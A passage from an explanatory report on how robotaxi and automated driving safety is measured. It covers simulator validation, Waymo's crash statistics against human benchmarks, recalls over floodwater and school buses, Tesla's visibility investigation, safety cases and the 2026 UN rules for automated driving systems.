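Here θ̂ₛ is the failure rate estimated in simulation, θ̂ᵣ is the rate estimated from real driving, ε is the largest difference the tester will accept, and 1 − α is the required confidence. The two estimates can differ because of random variation in the simulated or real runs, or because of a fault in the simulator. More runs reduce the effect of random variation, but correcting the fault requires a better simulator.

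Their example uses invented data on near misses, with an accepted difference of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence:

| Data | Scenarios | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road | 500 | 17 | 3.40% | |
| Simulator | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Same simulator, more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 2,000 | 58 | 2.90% | Just over 95% |

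Once the improved simulator qualifies, the tester runs it 50,000 times and gets a crash rate of 2.83%, with a narrow margin of error. The tester then widens the margin by 2 percentage points on each side to allow for the simulator's possible error, which gives a real-world crash rate between 0.7% and 5.0%, with 90% confidence.

But the 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower range, about 2.1% to 4.7%, at the same confidence. Adding the 50,000 simulated runs therefore made the estimate less precise in this example. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller accepted difference or more simulated data would make the result more useful. But more simulated runs would barely narrow the combined range, because nearly all of its width comes from the 2 percentage points added on each side. A smaller accepted difference would take more road data to certify.

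This becomes a serious obstacle when the failures are crashes. To be useful, the accepted difference would have to be a fraction of the crash rate, which is about 3 per million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, measuring a crash rate near the human level to within 20% takes about 51 million miles of real driving, and a developer who had driven that far would have much less need of the simulator. The road data also have to come from the same software, or from a version that behaves the same way.

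REF is more practical for frequent events such as hard braking and near misses. A simulator that reproduces these correctly is more believable for crashes, although an unusual sensing failure may cause a crash without any increase in near misses. A simulator can also produce the right failure rate with the wrong failures. For example, the rates agree if a car has 17 near misses on the road, all with pedestrians, and 17 in simulation, all with trucks. Zhao and colleagues therefore intend REF to supplement other measures of fidelity. They also suggest treating missed hazards and false alarms differently, because a hazard that the simulator misses is far worse.

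The procedure could also produce a simulator that matches those 500 road scenarios but is no better at predicting others. This could happen because a tester whose simulator fails can keep adjusting it and comparing it with the same data until it passes. Using new road scenarios for the final check would prevent this but would cost more.

Few researchers have made even the simpler comparison of how often a car fails in simulation and in reality. Fremont and colleagues and Lambertenghi and colleagues each did a few dozen physical runs, enough to show that the gap exists but far too few to measure it for an event as rare as a crash.

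### Learned simulators

Some developers want to replace hand-built simulators with world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings to generate what happens next. GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, produces realistic driving videos from a mixture of video, text and driving commands. A tester could ask for a cyclist in heavy rain without programming either. Because the output is video, testers could also use it to evaluate a network that drives directly from camera images.

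In their 2025 review of world models that generate video, Sun and colleagues conclude that the videos look realistic but the behavior in them often isn't. Road users interact in implausible ways, vehicles move as no real vehicle could, and both problems get worse as the simulation continues. This restricts world models to short scenarios. Many learned traffic models that don't generate video are similarly limited, to about 8 seconds. A crash that begins with a cut-in and ends with a rear-end collision after a slow recovery could easily take longer. Sun and colleagues were presenting their own, more conventional simulator, so they had a reason to stress these weaknesses. But in October 2026, Liu and colleagues still described simulating human driving accurately over long periods as a significant challenge, and called world models a promising way to address it.

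A convincing video is also poor evidence that a simulation matches reality. The synthetic fog that volunteers found more realistic did not produce the best detector. A generated pedestrian may look perfect but step off the curb at the wrong moment or stop more often than real people do, and a viewer would probably not notice.

Rare events are likely to be the hardest part. A world model learns from recordings that contain few crashes, so it has little data on how people behave in the last second before one. It might generate a crash on request, but a tester who wants a crash rate also needs to know how often that crash would occur in natural traffic. In the Michigan simulator, every dangerous move has a stated probability, which makes the reweighting possible. With a video generator, the tester would have to find a way to calculate the probability of a particular cut-in from a network that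 produces images, then check it against how often real drivers cut in.

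## What deployed vehicles have shown

Outsiders can calculate a robotaxi fleet's actual crash rate, rather than estimate it from a simulation of traffic, if the operator publishes both its crashes and its mileage. Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage data for this. According to its safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

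The page compares the fleet with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it gives. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
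| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |

Gaps this large cannot be due to chance. If the figures are misleading, the error must be in how Waymo counted its own crashes or how it estimated those of human drivers.

### Matching the roads

Waymo calculates the human crash rate by dividing crashes in police records from the counties where it operates by local estimates of miles driven. It uses only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little. It includes crashes regardless of fault and counts the vehicles involved, both for its own cars and for human drivers, so that it doesn't compare crashes with crashed vehicles.

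It then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so they average 3 overall. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, its benchmark should be 5.2.

The any-injury benchmark is also adjusted to include the 32% of injury crashes missing from police reports. Without this adjustment, human drivers would have about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two benchmarks are not adjusted this way, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

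Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes may be too low, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm that an injury was serious and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get a report in time. With only three confirmed crashes, a few missing ones would matter, but even ten more would leave Waymo 78% below the benchmark.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should.

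### The insurers' count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The three researchers read the description of every ADS crash that companies reported to the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. At least two of the three had to agree, and they counted the "maybes" as reportable.

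Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little.

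The judgment about which crashes people report is subjective, but the researchers could check it against police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers called reportable, 42% of those they called possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. The rates fall in the expected order, but since police were not involved in 32% of the reportable group, the researchers probably counted some Waymo crashes that were never reported to the police.

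Their human injury rates are also useful as a check on Waymo's benchmark, because they contain no correction for unreported crashes and no adjustment toward busy districts. All the figures here are injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Waymo, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | Human drivers, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
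| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

For San Francisco, the two crash rates for human drivers differ by a factor of more than five. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark reflects where its cars drive, including the densest parts. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable in principle, but its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on that adjustment.

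Even compared with the lower human rates, Waymo has 47% to 63% fewer injury crashes in each city. That comparison is biased against Waymo, because its count includes any alleged injury, while the human count includes only injuries in police records. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these streets, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the narrow interval around 82% suggests.

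### The crashes that remain

Waymo has cut some kinds of injury crash far more than others:

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% fewer |
| Rear-end collision | 88 | 169 | 48% fewer |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% fewer |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
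| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% fewer |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and usually the other driver hits the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers all operators of automated driving systems (ADS), finds the same pattern in the more severe rear-end crashes. In those crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every rear-end crash between them has one striking driver and one struck driver.

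Critics may suspect that robotaxis contribute to these crashes by braking unexpectedly, but this can be hard to judge. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit the car ahead and pushed it into an empty Waymo that had stopped. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that both drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian, and the police cited the driver behind for following too closely.

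Waymo's cars show no sign of being rear-ended more often per mile than other cars, as they should be if odd braking were a serious problem. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, though with only 13 crashes the uncertainty interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. Robotaxis reduce this type of crash much less than they reduce others.

Small numbers in early data can also make real improvements hard to detect. Teoh and colleagues counted only three cyclist crashes, and their estimate ranged from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's later count of 9 against 65 is far more informative, although it uses different definitions.

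Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a crash with fewer people in it is less likely to injure someone. About half of Waymo's driverless crashes happened with nobody in the car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compared how often severe ADS and human crashes caused an injury, and attributed about 42% of the difference to empty vehicles. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are down by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the improvement.

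Raw crash counts can rise even as the crash rate falls. According to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. But its mileage grew much faster, from about 5 million miles in 2024 to about 62 million over the next year and a half. The rate fell from about 14 reported crashes per million miles to less than 7. Some of that drop occurred because federal regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025.

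### Deaths

Three people had died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo by October 2026, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In the first, on January 19, 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a human driver hit the line of cars at 98 mph, according to Miller's *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026). The impact pushed another car into the Waymo and killed someone in that other car. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. In August 2026, a driver in Dallas hit a pedestrian, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

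The first two fall within the 271.3 million miles. At the 2024 national rate, human driving over that distance would result in 3.2 deaths. That rate is based on deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, so data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. In the urban areas they studied, excluding freeways, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

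Two fatal crashes is fewer than the six expected at the human rate, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as the human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 20% more. Traffic deaths have also fallen since 2021. If the local human rate is now a fifth lower, the expected number is 4.8, and the chance of two or fewer rises to 14%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

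Excluding the two deaths because Waymo was not to blame would be wrong unless the human total also excluded crashes that other people caused. A tester could count only the fatal crashes that each side caused. With none caused by a Waymo, the 3/n limit is 1.1 per 100 million miles. If human drivers cause about half of the fatal crashes they are in, which is only a guess, their rate for those crashes is also 1.1. The evidence would then be at the edge of significance, which is roughly consistent with Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles.

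If Waymo's cars continue to be in fatal crashes at the same rate, the interval will soon narrow enough to barely exclude the human rate, at about 410 million miles.

Serious injuries offer indirect evidence about deaths, because a car that prevents 95% of serious-injury crashes probably prevents many deaths too. But it may not prevent the same proportion of deaths. Among human drivers, about one in ten crashes with a serious injury or death is fatal. Waymo's two deaths are presumably among its three crashes of this kind. Three crashes are too few to establish that Waymo's serious crashes are more likely to be fatal, but there is a plausible reason they would be. An ADS can avoid crashes caused by its own speeding or inattention, but it can do little about another car that hits a stationary line of traffic at 98 mph.

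### What the critics dispute

In July 2026, a report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans claimed that Waymo's rate of crashes involving a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. The researchers have since retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026), which had reported the claim. Waymo's rate was based on three crashes, including the one with the 98 mph driver. Even with perfect data, chance variation in such a small count means that the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

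The retracted report's question about which drivers to compare Waymo with was fair, because a robotaxi ride often replaces one with a professional driver, who is sober and may be more careful than average. Waymo says no public data cover the crashes and mileage of ride-hailing drivers well enough for a comparison. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers is equally hard to build, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The 82% reduction therefore compares Waymo with the average car on the road, which may not be the car a passenger would otherwise take.

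Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects that nobody will know the net effect of robotaxis at scale for years. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) also argues that the answer is unknown. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that anyone can download the crash data, and that outside journalists check how Waymo classifies its crashes and have occasionally found errors. One such check, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

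The Argument is right about Waymo's injury crashes, because the public data on them are good enough to settle the direction of the effect. Bloomberg's doubt is still justified for deaths and for other companies. Koopman also stresses the doubt about other companies, and Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors closed in 2024, is a good reason to take it seriously. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, then pulled over to the curb with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet. Waymo's mileage can't be used to predict whether another company's car would do the same.

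### Crashes in the dark and on wet roads

The best-known comparison of automated and human-driven crashes by light and weather is now mainly of historical interest. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones in similar conditions. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, the automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

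The dawn and dusk result is plausible because low sun can dazzle a camera, but it cannot show how today's driverless cars perform at dusk. The study grouped driverless cars with cars using driver assistance, and it had no mileage for each condition. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless-car crashes than of human-driver crashes. This does not directly contradict the earlier turning result, because the two studies measured different things.

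Teoh and colleagues recorded the light and road surface for Waymo's 64 crashes. Of these, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, but robotaxis may do more of their driving at night. Over its 50 million miles, Waymo had 26 crashes in the dark, or 0.52 per million miles driven at any hour, compared with 1.09 for human drivers. So Waymo's cars also crashed less per mile in the dark, unless they did less than half as large a share of their driving in the dark as human drivers did, which seems unlikely for a taxi service.

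The researchers could not answer the same question for dawn and dusk from the data, because they had to count those hours as daylight. The question also remains unresolved for wet roads, because only two of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on them.

Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study's claim that over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happen in ordinary conditions, but this claim also omits the mileage driven in those conditions. Human drivers have a similarly high share. Of the human crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 94% happened on dry roads and 5% on wet ones. If 3% of the miles were driven on wet roads (an invented figure), each wet mile would have had about 1.7 times the crash risk of a dry one.

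### Driving into floodwater

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a dangerous fault if the fault appears rarely or usually hurts nobody. In 2026, for example, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could slow the car down for standing water but still drive into it.

The software needed to judge whether the car could cross the water at all. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle and would earn credit in most wet-weather driving tests, but it doesn't help in deep water, since about a foot of moving water can carry away a small car. Cameras and lidar mostly measure the water's surface, so the car has to infer the depth from other evidence, such as a submerged curb or the shape of the road on its map. Driving on a wet track that drains properly does not test this judgment.

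Waymo's road mileage was also a poor sample of flooding. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of the 271.3 million miles. Blasting News' *Waymo apre i robotaxi a tutti a Dallas* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Waymo suspended its service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Atlanta because its cars were struggling with flooded roads in heavy rain. Of those four cities, only Atlanta appears in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, and it contributes 3% of the miles, so Waymo could not have learned much about this problem from a very good average over the other cities.

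A single storm can also flood dozens of streets in an hour, and because every car in the fleet runs the same software, many could make the same mistake at once. Human drivers drive into floodwater too, and some drown, but drivers on the same street make different decisions. A calculation that treats each mile as an independent trial will underestimate how many cars could get into trouble in one storm.

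Waymo responded with software updates that keep its cars away from areas at risk of flooding in bad weather. This narrows the ODD and should prevent most encounters with floodwater. It helps less when a street floods unexpectedly, because the car still has to recognize deep water and turn back.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December. The company said nobody had been hurt and acknowledged that its cars should behave better around school buses.

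The problem continued after the update. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes that autumn and said five of them came after Waymo had told it about software changes. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall worked. Most of the incidents the agency counted had happened after the fix.

That does not necessarily mean the cars got worse, because Waymo's fleet grew quickly over the same period. If it had, for example, 10 incidents in 50 million miles before an update and 20 in 200 million miles after it, two-thirds of the incidents would come after the update even though the rate had halved. But a driver's duty to stop for a school bus is absolute, so a repair that leaves dozens of illegal passes has not worked, even if the rate fell.

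Crash statistics are unlikely to reveal that a car illegally passes buses. If a child stepped out during one illegal pass in 1,000, and the car stopped in time in 99% of those cases, it would hit one child in every 100,000 passes. Waymo's cars could break this law thousands of times before the injury figures showed any effect. Waymo's collision avoidance tests are also likely to miss the fault, because they count collisions in emergencies that other road users start, and passing a bus is the car's own decision. A test would catch the fault only if it scored whether the car obeyed the law.

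Failures to stop for school buses are hard to fix, and that difficulty is as informative as the failures themselves. The car has to recognize the lights and the arm from every angle, work out whether a median exempts it, and stay stopped until the lights go off. An engineer can fix the recorded failures and confirm in simulation that they no longer occur, but the car may still fail if the next bus is at a different angle or behind a truck.

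Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis by individual incidents like these instead of by the net number of crashes. An 82% reduction elsewhere is little comfort to a parent whose child nearly stepped in front of a car. Both kinds of evidence matter to engineers, because the average shows how much harm the fleet does now and the incidents show specific faults that could do more harm later.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

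NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns driver assistance, so the crashes it covers cannot be counted in the record of driverless cars. It began in October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla using Full Self-Driving drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of those crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation now covers nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles.

The central problem is that the system failed to detect that its cameras were impaired. Poor visibility would be much less dangerous if the system detected it in time to slow down and alert the driver to take over. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 meters every second. If the driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car covers 58 meters before it starts to slow down, so a warning one second before a crash comes too late for the driver to brake.

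Detection scores do not measure whether a system notices this. Tesla's system relies on cameras, so it has no lidar or radar data to check against when an image looks like an empty road.

Tesla maintains that the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, and its manuals warn that glare, fog and dirt can impair the cameras. This fairly describes who is responsible, and in some of these conditions an attentive driver could see more than the cameras did. But a driver who has watched the system work for hours has less reason to expect a sudden failure, and a system that doesn't detect that its cameras are impaired won't warn the driver to pay attention.

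The investigation covers nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles those vehicles drove on Full Self-Driving in fog or glare. The figures therefore don't show whether such crashes are rare or how the system compares with human drivers in the same conditions. The investigation can establish that the fault exists and how it works. A supervised test program could have looked for the fault by driving into low sun and recording when the warning came.

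A driverless car has nobody to take over, so the system must notice a problem and stop safely by itself. Tesla restricts its robotaxi service partly because of what its cars have trouble seeing. When Tesla moved the service's closing time in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. in October 2026, Elon Musk said the main obstacle to running later was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, the L.A. Times reported.

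### What fleet records leave out

Waymo chose the cities where it drove these miles, and they have little snow. Its human benchmark comes from the same cities, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show how the vehicles would perform in a Minneapolis winter. The comparison also covers only surface streets. Freeways have fewer intersections and much higher speeds, so the proportion of crashes that are fatal may change when a fleet moves onto them.

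The software also changes. Waymo pools the miles driven by every version because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyze. Recent versions account for most of those miles, since the fleet has grown so fast, but the pooled results don't describe any single version, and the next one could be better or worse.

Federal crash reports are uneven because they were meant to find defects and because the companies write them. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, and nearly all the descriptions were partly redacted. Companies also fill in the same form differently. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none" as the driver type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* shows that searching the 2021 to 2024 reports for "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

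Operators tow a robotaxi whenever it can't resume driving by itself, so a tow doesn't reliably indicate a severe crash, though analysts often treat it as a sign of one. The federal data contain 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Counting tows would make robotaxi crashes look much more severe than they are.

The reports also contain no mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks such reports below studies that include mileage, because they record that an event happened but not how many chances it had to happen. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The institute's researchers want every operator to report its mileage by month and location.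 Until then, the public can calculate a crash rate only for companies that volunteer their mileage, and a company with a bad record has little reason to volunteer it.

Even perfect crash reporting would reveal a dangerous update only after it had caused crashes. If an update doubled Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the change would probably stand out after about 7.5 million miles, which the fleet was driving in little more than two weeks last winter. But if the update doubled only the rate of crashes with a serious injury or death, the fleet would have to drive about 450 million miles, far more than in its whole history to June 2026, to have even a roughly 50% chance of showing a statistically significant increase. Over those miles, the cars would be in about ten such crashes instead of five.

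## How companies and regulators combine the evidence before release

Before its cars carry passengers, a developer has no fleet crash record. It has track runs, simulations and supervised road miles, but none of these is enough alone. Developers usually combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case breaks that overall claim, which nobody can test directly, into smaller, testable ones.

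### A safety case for moderate rain

Suppose an invented company wants to run robotaxis on city streets at up to 35 mph in moderate rain, which it defines as 2.5 to 7.5 millimeters an hour. Its main claim is that the car is acceptably safe in such rain. To make "acceptably" checkable, the company adds that its cars will be in no more police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets in the same rain. Four smaller claims support this one:

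| Claim | Track evidence | Simulation evidence | Evidence from supervised road driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects people and vehicles at least 45 meters ahead | Dummies and soft cars under sprinklers | Recordings of dry streets with rain added | Wet-day recordings, checked against what the sensors found at closer range |
| It can stop within 45 meters | Braking from 35 mph on wet asphalt | Slopes, worn tires and a full load | Grip measured during ordinary braking |
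| It copes with the way people behave in rain | Very little, since dummies follow a script | Hurrying pedestrians and drivers who brake late | Near misses and takeovers on wet days |
| It notices when the rain exceeds the limit, and stops somewhere safe | Sprinklers turned up during a run | Sudden downpours on every mapped street | The car's rain estimates compared with local gauges |

The first two claims depend on each other. At 35 mph the car covers 15.6 meters a second. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 meters per second squared, it stops in about 32 meters, which is 13 meters less than the 45-meter detection distance. If a new lens coating cut the detection distance to 30 meters, the braking tests would still be correct, but the argument would fail because the car could no longer stop in time.

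Even a crash-free road record in moderate rain gives the company almost no evidence for its main claim, because it covers too few miles. If moderate rain falls during 4% of driving hours, a million supervised miles include about 40,000 in such rain. Even if human drivers crashed twice as often in rain as on average, they would have only about 0.26 police-reported crashes in those 40,000 miles.

The company has to calculate the crash rate by multiplying the chance of a crash in each scenario by how often that scenario occurs in the operational design domain (ODD), then adding the results. Op den Camp and de Gelder also multiply by the likely injuries, to estimate harm as well as crashes. The company gets the frequencies from road driving and the crash probabilities from simulation, and uses track tests to check the simulator. An error in any of these inputs leads to an error in the final estimate.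 If pedestrians step out in the rain three times as often as the company thinks, its estimate for those crashes will be a third of what it should be, even if the simulator is accurate.

The assumption most likely to fail is that rainfall is a good measure of the danger. Three hours of moderate rain over a blocked drain can flood a street while the rain gauge still shows a permitted value. If the car can brake at only 2 meters per second squared on standing water, it needs about 69 meters to stop, but it is sure to detect objects only within 45 meters. Sprinkler tests on a track that drains well would not reveal this problem. Waymo's recall over flooded roads involved a similar gap between handling wet streets and recognizing deep water.

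The company could repair the argument by adding a limit on standing water and a fifth claim that the car recognizes it, which would need new evidence. It would also have to redo part of the work for each city. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, explains that some parts of a safety case, such as a review of dangerous stretches of the route, apply to only one location.

### ISO 21448, ISO 34502 and UL 4600

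Three standards help developers decide what belongs in such an argument. ISO 21448 requires engineers to look for conditions that trigger hazards without any malfunction, such as truck spray that hides a cyclist. They must then reduce the known risks and argue that the unknown ones are rare enough.

ISO 34502 describes a process for scenario-based testing. It groups the causes of critical scenarios into perception (such as heavy spray), surrounding traffic (a sudden cut-in) and vehicle control (a slippery bend). The developer then has to show that the car avoids reasonably foreseeable crashes that a competent, careful human driver could prevent.

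UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Koopman led, requires a complete safety case and independent assessment. The case must address long lists of subjects, including maintenance and misuse, but the standard does not require a particular road test or crash rate. ISO's newer document, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, also describes how to build a safety case in layers. A method from the University of York makes checking the list of hazardous scenarios a separate activity, which would give someone on the rain project the job of looking for scenarios missing from the list.

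### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It voted on the same requirements twice, once for each of two treaties with different members. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 is binding in the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU members, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply it accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template that the United States, China, Canada and others can choose to put into national law.

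Regulation No. 185 enters into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. The treaty notice, dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so (United Nations, 2026). A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald also expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the timing as "roughly one month". The GTR has no equivalent date, because each country decides whether and when to adopt it.

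Under both texts, the manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until after sale. Auditors check this system, and in the rain example they might ask who has the authority to stop the service after a near miss and whether that person also has a launch deadline to meet. The manufacturer also submits a safety case showing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

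Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main provisions of Regulation No. 185, which requires evidence from simulation, tracks and roads but does not set a fixed list of track maneuvers that every car must complete. Manufacturers have to cover normal driving, critical situations and failures such as a broken sensor. The assessor judges the coverage of the simulation, track and road tests together, so a manufacturer could use simulation to fill a gap in its track program if it can justify doing so.

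Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, asserts in its post that miles driven are not evidence. That goes further than the paragraphs the post quotes, since road testing is one of the three required kinds of evidence. The regulation also lets the manufacturer propose its own coverage measure and target, which leaves room for the arbitrary choices that Zhao and colleagues criticized.

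The rules cover weather mainly through the ODD. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft GTR, manufacturers must describe the weather and lighting the system is meant to work in, but the text sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. It therefore gives no rainfall rate at which every car must detect a pedestrian. The invented company would choose its own limit of 7.5 millimeters an hour. Because Regulation No. 185 requires evidence from conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries, the company would also have to show what the car does at 7 and 12 millimeters an hour.

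The draft requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of tools. Op den Camp and de Gelder would extend the checks to the scenario database and the models of sensors, vehicles and weather. For the rain case, that means placing the same dummy under real sprinklers and in simulated rain, and comparing when the car detects it.

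### Confirmatory tests and monitoring

Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. In an April 2026 proposal, the European Commission explained that an assessor may choose scenarios from the safety case and the system's description, and may test inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain (ODD), according to GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor who doubted the rain limit could use sprinklers to exceed it and check whether the car detected this. SAE, the engineering society, proposed that assessors could also request evidence on situations missing from the manufacturer's tests.

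When a car fails an assessor's test, draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have the manufacturer repeat the test. If the manufacturer gets the same result, it develops a remedy. If not, it discusses the discrepancy with the assessor. This is a weak point in the process because a car that fails only some of the time may well pass the repeats, so passing them would not show that the assessor was wrong.

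That guidance was still unfinished in the autumn. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as a possible adoption date, after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. In October, British officials pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

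After approval, the manufacturer must still monitor its cars in service, record safety data and report what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls "critical and significant occurrences". Regulators would also like warnings that come before crashes. At the October meeting, the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. When one crash was paired with one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time.

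A measure that flags risky stretches of driving is good for comparing fleets but poor for raising an alarm about a single car. Suppose it flags 80% of the stretches that end in a crash and 20% of those that don't, and one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash. It would produce about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it caught. A regulator could still learn something if the share of flagged stretches doubled after a software update.

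### Why the drafters relied less on pass/fail tests

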